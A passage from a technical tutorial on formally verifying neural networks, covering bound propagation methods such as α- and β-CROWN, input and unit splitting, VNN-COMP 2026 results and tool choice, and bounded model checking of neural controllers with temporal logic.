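The verifier first folds the output condition into the network. The property a·y ≤ b holds if f = b − a·y is never negative, and f is just one more linear layer. The verifier then needs a lower bound on f. For a ReLU unit whose weighted sum z lies between l and u, it uses these lines:

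- If u ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0.
- If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z.
- If l < 0 < u, then α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

For N and the property y ≤ 3.5, the steps are:

1. Write f = 3.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2).
2. Replace each ReLU by a line. A unit with a negative weight in f needs its upper line, and a unit with a positive weight needs its lower line. Both weights are −1 here, so f ≥ 3.5 − ½(z1 + 2) − ½(z2 + 2) = 1.5 − ½·z1 − ½·z2.
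3. Substitute the weighted sums, which gives f ≥ 1.5 − x1.
4. Find the smallest value over the input box. It is 0.5, at x1 = 1, so the property holds.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer until it reaches the inputs. Step 4 is always easy for a box, because the verifier just sets each input to whichever end of its range makes f smaller. The procedure consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once.

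The lines require l and u for every hidden unit. The verifier gets these bounds by treating each unit as the output and running the same backward pass. Each layer needs its own pass through all earlier layers, so the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

### Choosing the slopes

The upper line has a fixed slope, but the verifier can choose α for the lower line. The choice matters for the property y ≥ x1. This property is true because y is at least 0 and at least 2·x1, and therefore at least their average. With f = y − x1, both units have positive weights and need their lower lines:

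| Slope α for both units | Lower bound on f | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x1 | −1 |
| 1 | x1 | −1 |
| ½ | 0 | 0 |

Only α = ½ proves the property. In large networks nobody can guess the best slopes, so *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tunes them by gradient ascent, the kind of method used to train networks. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop tuning at any time and remain sound.

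This version is called α-CROWN. If l and u stayed fixed, a linear program with the best choice of lines would give the same bound. But α-CROWN can also tune the slopes that determine l and u, so it can produce tighter bounds than the linear program.

### Using the split constraints

Suppose a verifier leaves both slopes at 0 and splits both units of N instead. When both units are off, y is 0 and f is −x1. The minimum of −x1 over the input square is −1, at x1 = 1, so the verifier cannot discard this case. But the units are not both off at x1 = 1, because the case requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, which together imply x1 ≤ 0. CROWN ignores these constraints when it minimises over the input square, and the verifier has no units left to split.

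Xu and colleagues point out that branching with CROWN alone is therefore incomplete, so they call a linear programming solver when necessary to check whether a case is possible.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build the constraints into the bound. They multiply each constraint by a number β ≥ 0 and add it to f. In the case above, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are at most 0, so adding multiples of them can only lower f:

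f ≥ −x1 + β1·(x1 + x2) + β2·(x1 − x2).

With β1 = β2 = ½, the right side is 0 and the verifier can discard the case. The method tunes the multipliers together with the slopes, and again any allowed values give a valid bound. If a case is impossible, larger multipliers raise the bound without limit. For example, no input with x1 between 0.5 and 1 turns both units off, so restricting x1 to that range would make this case impossible. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with this method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

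They tested it on local robustness queries for three networks that classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with a limit of one hour per query. On the network called Base, the averages over 100 queries were:

| Method | Seconds | Cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound with linear programs (BaBSR) | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| α-CROWN, with occasional linear programs | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
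| β-CROWN | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

β-CROWN examined about 200 times as many cases as the linear programming method and still finished 20 times sooner. It spent roughly half a millisecond per case, compared with more than two seconds. The figures for the other two methods come from their own publications, so differences in hardware explain part of the gap.

A verifier can also stop before discarding every case and use the smallest bound among the remaining cases as a valid bound for the whole query. On one MNIST network, Wang and colleagues proved robustness this way for 70.5% of the test images, in about 21 seconds per image. A method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of relaxation that takes more computation, reached 43.4% and needed over 20 hours per image. Attacks showed that no method could exceed 76.5%.

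### Splitting inputs or units

A verifier can split the input box into smaller boxes instead of splitting on whether a unit is on. Splitting N's input box at x1 = 0.5 proves y ≤ 2.5 with only two cases. For x1 between 0.5 and 1, both weighted sums lie between −0.5 and 2, so the upper line becomes 0.8·(z + 0.5) and y ≤ 0.8·(2·x1 + 1) ≤ 2.4. For x1 between −1 and 0.5, the same calculation gives y ≤ 15/7 (about 2.14).

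The best cut depends on the query. For this one, cutting at x2 = 0 would have helped much less, because the bound for each half is still about 2.67.

Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu networks, which have five. A network that classifies CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 inputs, and halving each input's range once would give 2^3072 boxes. Verifiers therefore usually split units in image networks. Splitting a single unit also constrains many inputs at once.

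Unit splitting also always ends, because no relaxation is left once every unstable unit of a ReLU network has a fixed state. On N, the three cases in the earlier table prove y ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum. Input splitting never proves this bound, because x1 − x2 can be positive or negative in any box around the corner (1, 1), however small. The upper line therefore lies slightly above the ReLU, and the bound stays slightly above 2.

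The verifier must also choose which unit to split. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the best. With another rule, FSB, the verifier calculates actual bounds for a few of the top candidates before choosing. In the Base experiment, β-CROWN took 226 seconds on average with BaBSR and 118 with FSB.

### Mixed-integer programs, zonotopes and star sets

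The mixed-integer encoding from the previous section gives each ReLU a switch t. With known bounds l and u for z, the upper limits on h = ReLU(z) are h ≤ u·t and h ≤ z − l·(1 − t). A mixed-integer solver first lets t take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. It then branches on the switches. For N, the upper limits become h ≤ 2·t and h ≤ z + 2·(1 − t). Averaging the two gives h ≤ ½(z + 2), which is the triangle relaxation again. A mixed-integer solver therefore starts from the same enclosure as CROWN but must solve a linear program in every case. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks, with bounds from α-CROWN.

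The encoding depends heavily on good bounds. If z lies between −2 and 22, the line from the exact bounds allows h to be as large as about 1.8 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. If a single constant M = 22 replaced both −l and u, the relaxed conditions would allow h to be as large as 11.

*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows that, when minimising f, a last-layer unit with a positive weight needs no switch, because the minimisation already pushes h down to the larger of 0 and z. For N, proving y ≥ x1 requires no switches and proving y ≤ 2.5 requires two. The paper also proves that, assuming P ≠ NP, units in earlier layers still need one switch each. To avoid this limit, its verifier treats each layer in turn as the last one, which yields tighter bounds for later layers. In the paper's tests, the verifier reduced running time by up to 66.7% compared with β-CROWN.

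Zonotopes and star sets describe the set of values that a whole layer can produce. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. It passes through weighted sums exactly. Each unstable ReLU adds a new number e. For N, the relaxed output of a unit is ½·z + ½ + ½·e, so

y = x1 + 1 + ½·e1 + ½·e2,

which lies between −1 and 3. The lower end is worse than the 0 from interval arithmetic, because a zonotope is symmetric about its centre and cannot express the condition h ≥ 0.

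A star set can express the triangle because it also allows linear inequalities between the coefficients. A verifier can add the triangle's three inequalities for each unstable unit, which gives a range of 0 to 3 for N. It can instead split the set in two at each unstable unit, which keeps the result exact. Each output set then comes from a known region of inputs, so the verifier can describe all counterexamples instead of returning one. For example, if the specification is y ≤ 1.5 and both units are on, the counterexamples are exactly the inputs with x1 > 0.75.

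| Method | Range of y for N | What stays exact | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | stable ReLUs, but no relations between units | one forward pass |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | weighted sums and stable ReLUs | one more vector per unstable unit |
| CROWN | 0 to 3 | weighted sums and stable ReLUs | one backward pass per bound |
| Star set with triangles | 0 to 3 | the same, plus linear constraints | one linear program per bound |
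| Star sets with splitting | 0 to 2 | everything | up to 2^n sets for n unstable units |
| Mixed-integer program | 0 to 2 | everything | up to 2^n switch settings |

Zonotopes and star sets are especially useful when the outputs feed into another calculation, such as a model of a vehicle's motion.

### "And", "or" and equalities

Many properties contain several inequalities. For example, φ5 of ACAS Xu requires four differences between scores to be positive. The verifier can bound each difference separately, with one row per difference in the added linear layer. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) describes adding one more layer that returns the minimum of the rows, so that the verifier only needs to show that one output is positive.

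When a property contains "or", they use the maximum instead. Bounding each part separately is then not enough, because different inputs can satisfy different parts. Take the property "y ≥ 1 or x1 ≤ 0.5" for N. The input (0, 0) violates the first part and (1, 0) violates the second, but no input violates both. To prove this, a verifier can use the fact that the larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them. Here,

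⅓·(y − 1) + ⅔·(0.5 − x1) = ⅓·(y − 2·x1).

The lower lines with slope 1 give y ≥ 2·x1, so this average is never negative. Therefore, for every input, at least one of y − 1 and 0.5 − x1 is non-negative.

To prove an equality such as y = 2·x1, the verifier must compute lower and upper bounds on y − 2·x1 that are both 0. It can do this for N when x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.5 and 0.5, because both units are then always on and no relaxation is needed. In deeper networks, relaxation usually leaves a gap between the two bounds, which the verifier has to close by splitting.

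Equalities in the precondition are easier to handle. If a query includes u1 = x1, the verifier can use one variable for both. Giving them separate ranges would discard the equality.

### Bounding two copies together

Discarding such equalities is particularly harmful when a query compares two copies of a network. Consider again the symmetry N(x1, x2) = N(x1, −x2), where the two copies output y and v. If the verifier bounds each copy separately, it finds y ≤ 3 and v ≥ 0, so it can only conclude y − v ≤ 3. Even with the exact range of each output, 0 to 2, it could only conclude y − v ≤ 2.

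Sharing the inputs tightens the bound a little. The verifier combines y ≤ x1 + 2 with v ≥ x1 to get y − v ≤ 2. The remaining error comes from relaxing each ReLU independently. The first unit of one copy and the second unit of the other have the same weighted sum, x1 + x2, but the calculation uses the upper line for one and the lower line for the other.

A relational domain tracks how quantities in the two copies are related, for example by bounding the difference between paired units. If the difference between the weighted sums of two paired units is between p and q, the difference between their ReLU outputs is between min(p, 0) and max(q, 0). To prove the symmetry, the verifier pairs each unit with the one that has the same weighted sum. Both differences are 0, so y − v = 0 follows without splitting.

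The quantized version of N from an earlier section is ReLU(x1 + 0.9·x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). The same method proves that its output stays within 0.1 of N's, because the two networks' first weighted sums differ by 0.1·x2 and their second weighted sums are equal.

The verifier has to pair the right units to get a tight bound. If it paired the units of the symmetry query by position, the weighted sums would differ by up to 2 in each pair, and the verifier could only conclude that the outputs differ by at most 4. A quantized network has an obvious pairing because its structure has not changed, but two independently trained networks may have no useful pairing.

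### Clip-and-Verify

A bound that fails to prove a property for all inputs often proves it for some of them. For y ≤ 2.5, the backward pass on N gives f ≥ 0.5 − x1, which proves the property for every input with x1 ≤ 0.5. The verifier can then shrink the box to 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1. The upper bound on y there is 2.4, as calculated above, so the property holds without splitting.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping and use it together with branch and bound. Split constraints can shrink the box in the same way. Their second technique, complete clipping, leaves the box alone and uses the constraints to tighten the bounds on individual hidden units. They illustrate both on a network with two units, −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 1:

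- z1 = x1 − 7·x2 + 6
- z2 = 5·x1 − x2 − 7
- output = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2)

Without further information, z2 can be as high as 5. Now consider the case where unit 1 is off, so z1 ≤ 0. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 5/7, which gives z2 ≤ −2.71. Complete clipping subtracts 5·z1 from z2, which cannot make it smaller:

z2 ≤ z2 − 5·z1 = 34·x2 − 37 ≤ −3.

Either bound shows that unit 2 is off too, so the output is 0 throughout this case. (The property in their example, that the output is never negative, is false for the full box, since the input (2, 1) gives −1.)

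The multiplier 5 cancels x1. With a single constraint, the best multiplier is always either 0 or one that cancels some input, so the verifier can find it by sorting a short list. With several constraints, the verifier improves one multiplier at a time. In tests on one ACAS Xu query, this took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor, while the linear programming solver Gurobi took about 2.5 seconds. The resulting bounds were off by less than 0.001 on average.

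Zhou and colleagues added both techniques to α,β-CROWN and tested them on three benchmarks that call for input splitting: ACAS Xu networks, neural controllers (lsnc) and networks used inside computer systems (nn4sys).

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, complete clipping | Seconds, no clipping | Seconds, relaxed clipping | Seconds, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 | 1,533,068 | 281 | 151 | 169 |
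| lsnc | 142,293,985 | 5,334,421 | 115 | 99 | 84 |
| nn4sys | 4,440,252 | 2,141,288 | 1,581 | 1,194 | 2,846 |

The number of cases is a poor measure of speed. Complete clipping removed 96% of the cases on the lsnc benchmark but saved only about a quarter of the time. On the nn4sys benchmark, it halved the number of cases but took 80% longer because each case required much more work.

These benchmarks were already nearly solved, and clipping verified only one more property, an ACAS Xu query that had previously timed out and now took about seven seconds. The gains were larger on stability properties of controllers for a simulated quadrotor, where the input box covers a wide range of physical states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN failed to finish either of two such tasks in three days. Complete clipping solved the first in 22 hours and the second in 29. Relaxed clipping needed 58 hours for the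 first and timed out on the second.

Image networks require unit splitting, and the improvement on them was smaller. On a benchmark of 200 queries about CIFAR-100 classifiers, β-CROWN verified 119, and clipping raised this to 126. Adding BICCOS, a method that learns extra constraints from discarded cases, brought the total to 131. At most 168 of the properties can be true, so up to 37 true properties may remain unverified.

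### Bounds for other activation functions

The lines for ReLU are simple because it has only two straight pieces. For other activation functions, such as GELU, experts have usually had to design suitable lines by hand. GELU, which language models such as GPT and BERT use, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, present a method called SLiR that works for almost any activation function g. The verifier picks a slope m and then shifts the line up just far enough to stay above the curve:

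g(z) ≤ m·z + b, where b is the largest value of g(z) − m·z for z between l and u.

A lower line uses the smallest value instead. Every slope m gives a valid line, so gradient methods can tune m the same way they tune α.

The sigmoid example from the previous section shows why the slope matters. In that example, y = σ(x) − 0.2·x for x between 0 and 4, and the tangent at x = 0 gave only the bound y ≤ 0.596. With slope m = 0.2, the shift b is about 0.531, so σ(x) ≤ 0.2·x + 0.531. This gives y ≤ 0.531, which is the true maximum.

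For sigmoid, a formula gives b directly. For functions without such a formula, SLiR encloses the curve once between two chains of straight segments and calculates every later shift from those chains. SLiR only needs a limit on how steep the function can be.

Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN on local robustness queries for MNIST networks. Both methods tuned their lines but did not split into cases. The last column gives the number of images, out of 100, for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound method could verify more.

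| Activation function | Verified by α-CROWN | Verified by SLiR | Not refuted by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| Swish | 47 | 76 | 86 |
| Mish | 6 | 66 | 92 |
| LiSHT | 9 | 86 | 95 |
| AtanSq | 3 | 25 | 88 |
| LogLog | failed to run | 32 | 85 |

The gain was small for GELU, where α-CROWN already has specially designed lines, and large for functions that α-CROWN has to break down into simpler operations. SLiR was slower in most of these tests, taking 5,794 seconds for GELU compared with α-CROWN's 3,488. On larger CIFAR-10 networks with GELU, SLiR verified 21 images and α-CROWN verified 14. With LiSHT, neither method verified any of the 56 images that the attack had failed to refute.

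## Choosing a verifier: what the competitions show

Published results for different verifiers are hard to compare because developers often test a new tool on a few networks assembled for that purpose (König, 2025, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*). The annual competition VNN-COMP runs every tool on the same problems. In 2026 it had thirteen entrants and 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

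### Rules and scores

A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. Speed earns no extra points, but the time limits are short, at 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers, 116 seconds for ACAS Xu and 100 seconds for several sets of image networks. The organisers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses between more processor cores and a graphics card. The top eight teams all chose a graphics card.

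Each problem belongs to one of 30 benchmarks. The best tool on a benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportion of that, with negative totals counted as zero. The regular track consists of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, and the extended track has the other six. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Place | Tool | Regular score (of 2,400) | Correct verdicts (of 3,373) | Wrong verdicts | Extended score (of 600) |
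|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 600.0 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | 574.0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | 478.0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | – |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | 271.3 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | 158.0 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 | – |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 | 178.0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 | – |
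| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 | – |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 | – |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 | – |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | – |

"Wrong" includes "violated" verdicts without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer blames its result on a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples out.

Small differences can change a tool's rank in this table. α,β-CROWN leads Vibecheck by 65 points, and 39 of those come from 14 traffic-sign problems. NeuralSAT got 86 sentence-classifier problems wrong, which cancelled out its 963 correct verdicts on that benchmark. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86, it would have finished just ahead of PyRAT.

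α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, in a field of seven. NeuralSAT's drop to fourth place probably doesn't mean that it got worse, since *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists the same version of its code as the 2026 report. PyRAT switched to a machine with a graphics card, and Vibecheck is new.

### Results by kind of property

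The verdicts of α,β-CROWN give a rough idea of what a good tool can decide within the time limits:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Holds | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller (lsnc) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
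| Remaining useful life (Collins) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. Three tools decided all 186 problems, and six more decided at least 95% of them. PyRAT proved φ1 on all 45 networks in under three seconds each, not counting startup time, whereas Reluplex had failed to prove it on four of them.

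The newer ACAS Xu benchmarks compare two networks or two copies of the same network. All 50 monotonicity properties were false, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. These results show that tools can read such queries and refute false properties, but not that they can prove monotonicity.

The benchmark with pairs of networks of the same structure is more informative. α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and found violations of four others. Vibecheck proved 34. PyRAT, which tracks relations between the two networks in each pair, proved 40 but found none of the four violations.

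On the cruise-control benchmark with a nonlinear condition, α,β-CROWN reported that 34 properties hold, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. The benchmark has only 50 problems, so tools must have received full points for opposite verdicts on at least one of them. The rules allow this when a counterexample violates the property only within a small numerical tolerance.

The two control benchmarks are closer to what a vehicle engineer needs. In cersyve, each file combines a controller, the equations of motion and a safety certificate, a function that defines a set of safe states. The verifier checks whether every state in this set respects the safety constraints and whether the system always stays in the set. Unlike local robustness, this property must hold over the whole bounded state space. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT decided all twelve problems.

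The lsnc benchmark concerns a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number. This number falls as the system moves, so the system must settle at its target. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the benchmark's properties, and both decided all 80 problems.

Most of the undecided problems involved image networks. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights and activations are mostly restricted to +1 and −1.

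### Which networks are hard to verify

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Eleven of the thirteen tools failed on the lsnc networks, which have 275 parameters, while α,β-CROWN proved every property of a VGG-16 network with 138 million. Some VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units stable.

The number of inputs is a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters. Seven benchmarks have at most six inputs, and α,β-CROWN decided 429 of their 430 problems, even though some of the networks have more than 60 million parameters. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input box itself into smaller boxes and check each one. With thousands of inputs, the result depends on how large an input change the property allows and how the network was trained.

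How a network was trained can even affect timeouts more than the size of the allowed change does. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 local robustness properties for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of the properties for one wide CIFAR-10 network, which was trained to resist changes of 2/255 per pixel value. It timed out on only 1.3% for a network of the same design that was trained for changes of 8/255 and tested at that radius. Training for the larger change probably made the network easier to bound, but it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 85% to 58%.

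The relusplitter benchmark shows the effect of unstable units more directly. It includes networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable units. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still decided all 120 problems, some of which use the original networks, but PyRAT decided only 94.

### SuperSimple, Vibecheck and SobolBox

Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a plain baseline. It searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the query. It never splits the problem into cases, and it ran without a graphics card.

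SuperSimple still decided 46% of the regular problems. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. So most of the false properties in the competition are easy to refute, and computationally intensive methods help mainly with proofs. There are exceptions, such as a malware-detection benchmark that can no longer distinguish good tools from plain ones, since SuperSimple decided 149 of its 150 problems.

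Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines nearly all the methods of the previous section and came first or tied for first on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Bak has developed verifiers for years and also supervises nnenum, which finished eleventh, so the result shows how much an expert can build with an AI agent. Someone without that background might not have noticed when the agent got a bound wrong. Vibecheck gave no wrong verdicts in the regular track, which is good evidence from testing that its code is correct, but the competition cannot detect every wrong "holds".

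SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, runs the network on evenly spread inputs and then searches around the most extreme outputs for a violation. If it finds none, and the range of outputs it found satisfies the property, it returns "holds". Unlike a sound verifier's range, this one may leave out outputs the network can produce. Das describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

SobolBox, which samples inputs, got credit for 204 "holds" verdicts. Of these, 115 were on ACAS Xu, where sampling works well because there are only five inputs. On the cGAN benchmark, it got credit for nine "holds" verdicts, although no other tool proved more than eight properties, but it also gave two wrong verdicts and scored zero. An engineer can use SobolBox to look for bugs but should treat its "holds" verdict as a passed test rather than a proof.

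### What the ranking leaves out

A "holds" verdict counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT returned "holds" for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The designers had already removed problems for which an attack found a counterexample, and no entrant found one for the problems that remained. A program that always answered "holds" would therefore have received the same score as ACT, 100. ACT may be right about all 200, but its score isn't evidence that it is. Its CIFAR-100 result gives more reason for doubt, since it proved only 35 properties there while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

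The choice of problems also affects the scores. Participants propose benchmarks and vote on them, and α,β-CROWN's developers proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track. Some designers filter their problems for difficulty. The CIFAR-100 set excludes properties that plain CROWN can prove, so an 80% success rate there is not an estimate of the rate for a typical image network. By a rough count, two-thirds of the problems concern local robustness or something close to it, and nearly half of those are the 1,080 sentence-classifier problems.

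Developers can also tune their tools to the benchmarks, which they see beforehand. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, lists settings for running α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu that turn on input splitting and allow 10,000 restarts of the attack. A new user would not guess these settings. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning of this kind, which may matter more to a new user than a difference of two places in the ranking.

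König tested eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image networks and found that the leading tools complement each other. On 2,500 problems with ReLU networks for MNIST, at least one of three GPU tools solved 2,308, but only 948 were solved by all three. On 600 problems with tanh networks for MNIST, VeriNet, which runs on CPUs, solved 556, while α,β-CROWN and another GPU tool together solved 319. On tanh networks for CIFAR-10, VeriNet solved none and the other two solved 497. Most of these tools date from the 2021 and 2022 competitions, so the results are old, but they are a good reason to try a second tool when the first returns "unknown".

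### Where to start

| Situation | Tool to try first | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with up to about six inputs | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck or PyRAT | turn on input splitting; NNV can return the whole set of counterexamples |
| ReLU network for images | α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck | compute plain CROWN bounds first, since they may be enough |
| Sigmoid, tanh, sine or transformer layers | α,β-CROWN | Bright supports only ReLU |
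| Network with weights and activations of ±1 | α,β-CROWN | expect counterexamples but no proofs |
| Two networks, or two copies of one | α,β-CROWN or PyRAT | write the query in VNN-LIB 2.0 |
| Rounding errors must not invalidate the proof | PyRAT without a graphics card | its developers claim floating-point soundness only for this mode |
| Another program must be able to check the proof | Marabou | it did not compete, and the competition does not yet require such proofs |
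| Only counterexamples are of interest | SuperSimple or SobolBox | ignore any "holds" from SobolBox |

NNV and n2v both include a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so an engineer who needs a proof must check which method produced the verdict.

Licences can also determine the choice of verifier. α,β-CROWN needs the commercial solver Gurobi for some problems, CORA and NNV need MATLAB, and PyRAT is closed source but free for academic research. n2v is fully open source.

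## Checking requirements over time by unrolling the control loop

A requirement on a vehicle covers many time steps, but a verifier needs a fixed list of conditions. Unrolling the control loop produces this list for a limited number of steps. The engineer copies the equations of the network and the plant once per step and connects the copies to form one large query of the kind described in earlier sections. Proving a property of all later steps requires an additional argument.

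Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Let d be the gap between them in metres, u the distance the car moves in one step, and d′ the gap one step later. The controller is a network with two ReLU units, and the plant has a single equation:

- u = ReLU(d − 2) − ReLU(d − 4)
- d′ = d − u

When the gap d is above 4 m, the car moves 2 m per step. Between 2 and 4 m, it closes the gap to exactly 2 m, and below 2 m it stands still. If the gap starts between 5 and 6 m, it is between 3 and 4 m after one step, reaches exactly 2 m after two steps, and stays there. The car must satisfy "always d ≥ 2", so that it never gets too close, and "eventually d ≤ 2", so that it arrives.

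### LTL on finite runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from basic statements about a single state, such as d ≥ 2, using "not", "and", "or", "implies" and operators that refer to later steps. The table defines these operators for a finite run with steps 0 to k. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

| Formula | True at step i if |
|---|---|
| p, a basic statement | state i satisfies p |
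| next φ | i is below k and φ is true at step i + 1 |
| eventually φ | φ is true at some step from i to k |
| always φ | φ is true at every step from i to k |
| φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step j from i to k, and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1 |

LTL was designed for infinite runs, and some formulas change their meaning on finite ones. "Always eventually p" means that p keeps recurring on an infinite run, but on a finite run it is true exactly when p is true at the last step. In an example from Manganaris and colleagues, an office robot must visit two offices repeatedly. Under the finite definition, it would have to be in both offices at once at the last step.

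Negating a formula also needs care at the last step. No next step exists there, so "not next p" is true but "next not p" is false. An engineer who treats the two as equivalent gives the solver a slightly different problem.

### Copying the network and the plant

Bounded model checking searches for a violation among all runs of up to k steps. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, apply it to networks that manage computer systems. Their tool, whiRL, joins the copies of a network into one larger network and passes it to Marabou. For the car and k = 2, the query contains:

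- 5 ≤ d0 ≤ 6
- u0 = ReLU(d0 − 2) − ReLU(d0 − 4) and d1 = d0 − u0
- u1 = ReLU(d1 − 2) − ReLU(d1 − 4) and d2 = d1 − u1
- the violation

"Always p" becomes "p at step 0 and p at step 1 and so on", while "eventually p" becomes the same list joined by "or". The solver needs the negation, which swaps "and" and "or":

| Requirement | Violation to search for | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p fails at some step from 0 to k | k + 1 |
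| eventually p | p fails at every step from 0 to k | 1 |
| p until q | q fails at every step, or p fails at some step before q has been true | k + 1 |
| always, if p then q within m steps | p is true at some step i, and q fails at every step from i to i + m | k − m + 1 |

The last row covers only triggers followed by at least m more observed steps. If one step lasts 0.1 seconds, a requirement such as "within 2 seconds" has m = 20.

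For the car, "always d ≥ 2" gives the violation "d0 < 2 or d1 < 2 or d2 < 2", and "eventually d ≤ 2" gives "d0 > 2 and d1 > 2 and d2 > 2". The answers are:

| k | Gap at step k | Violation of "always d ≥ 2" | Violation of "eventually d ≤ 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 6 | none | satisfiable |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | none | satisfiable, for example 5, 3 |
| 2 | 2 | none | none |

The two requirements together force the gap to be exactly 2 m, which would rarely happen in real arithmetic. A practical specification would use "eventually d ≤ 2.1".

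### What an answer for k steps proves

A violation of "always" within k steps proves that the requirement fails, but if the solver finds none, the requirement may still fail later. For "eventually", the absence of a violation within k steps proves that the requirement holds. The unsatisfiable query at k = 2 therefore proves that every run reaches 2 m, whereas the run 5, 3 at k = 1 shows only that the car needs more than one step.

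With a small change to the example, a failure appears only after many steps. The obstacle can now move by up to 0.1 m per step, so d′ = d − u + w with w between −0.1 and 0.1, and the requirement is "always d ≥ 1". If the obstacle moves 0.1 m towards the car at every step, the gap keeps shrinking because the car cannot reverse. It goes from 5 m to 2.9, 1.9, 1.8 and so on, reaching 1.0 m at step 11 and 0.9 m at step 12. No run fails sooner, so the check passes for every k up to 11 and fails for k = 12.

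One system that Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* was an inverted pendulum that a network has to keep upright. The pendulum's angle and angular velocity start within 0.35 of zero and must stay within 0.5 of zero. The system met this requirement for the first 50 steps, but their tool, SyReNN, found a counterexample at step 51.

They compared SyReNN with Reluplex on three controllers, with a limit of one hour each:

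| System | Steps checked by SyReNN | Steps checked by Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (counterexample) | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

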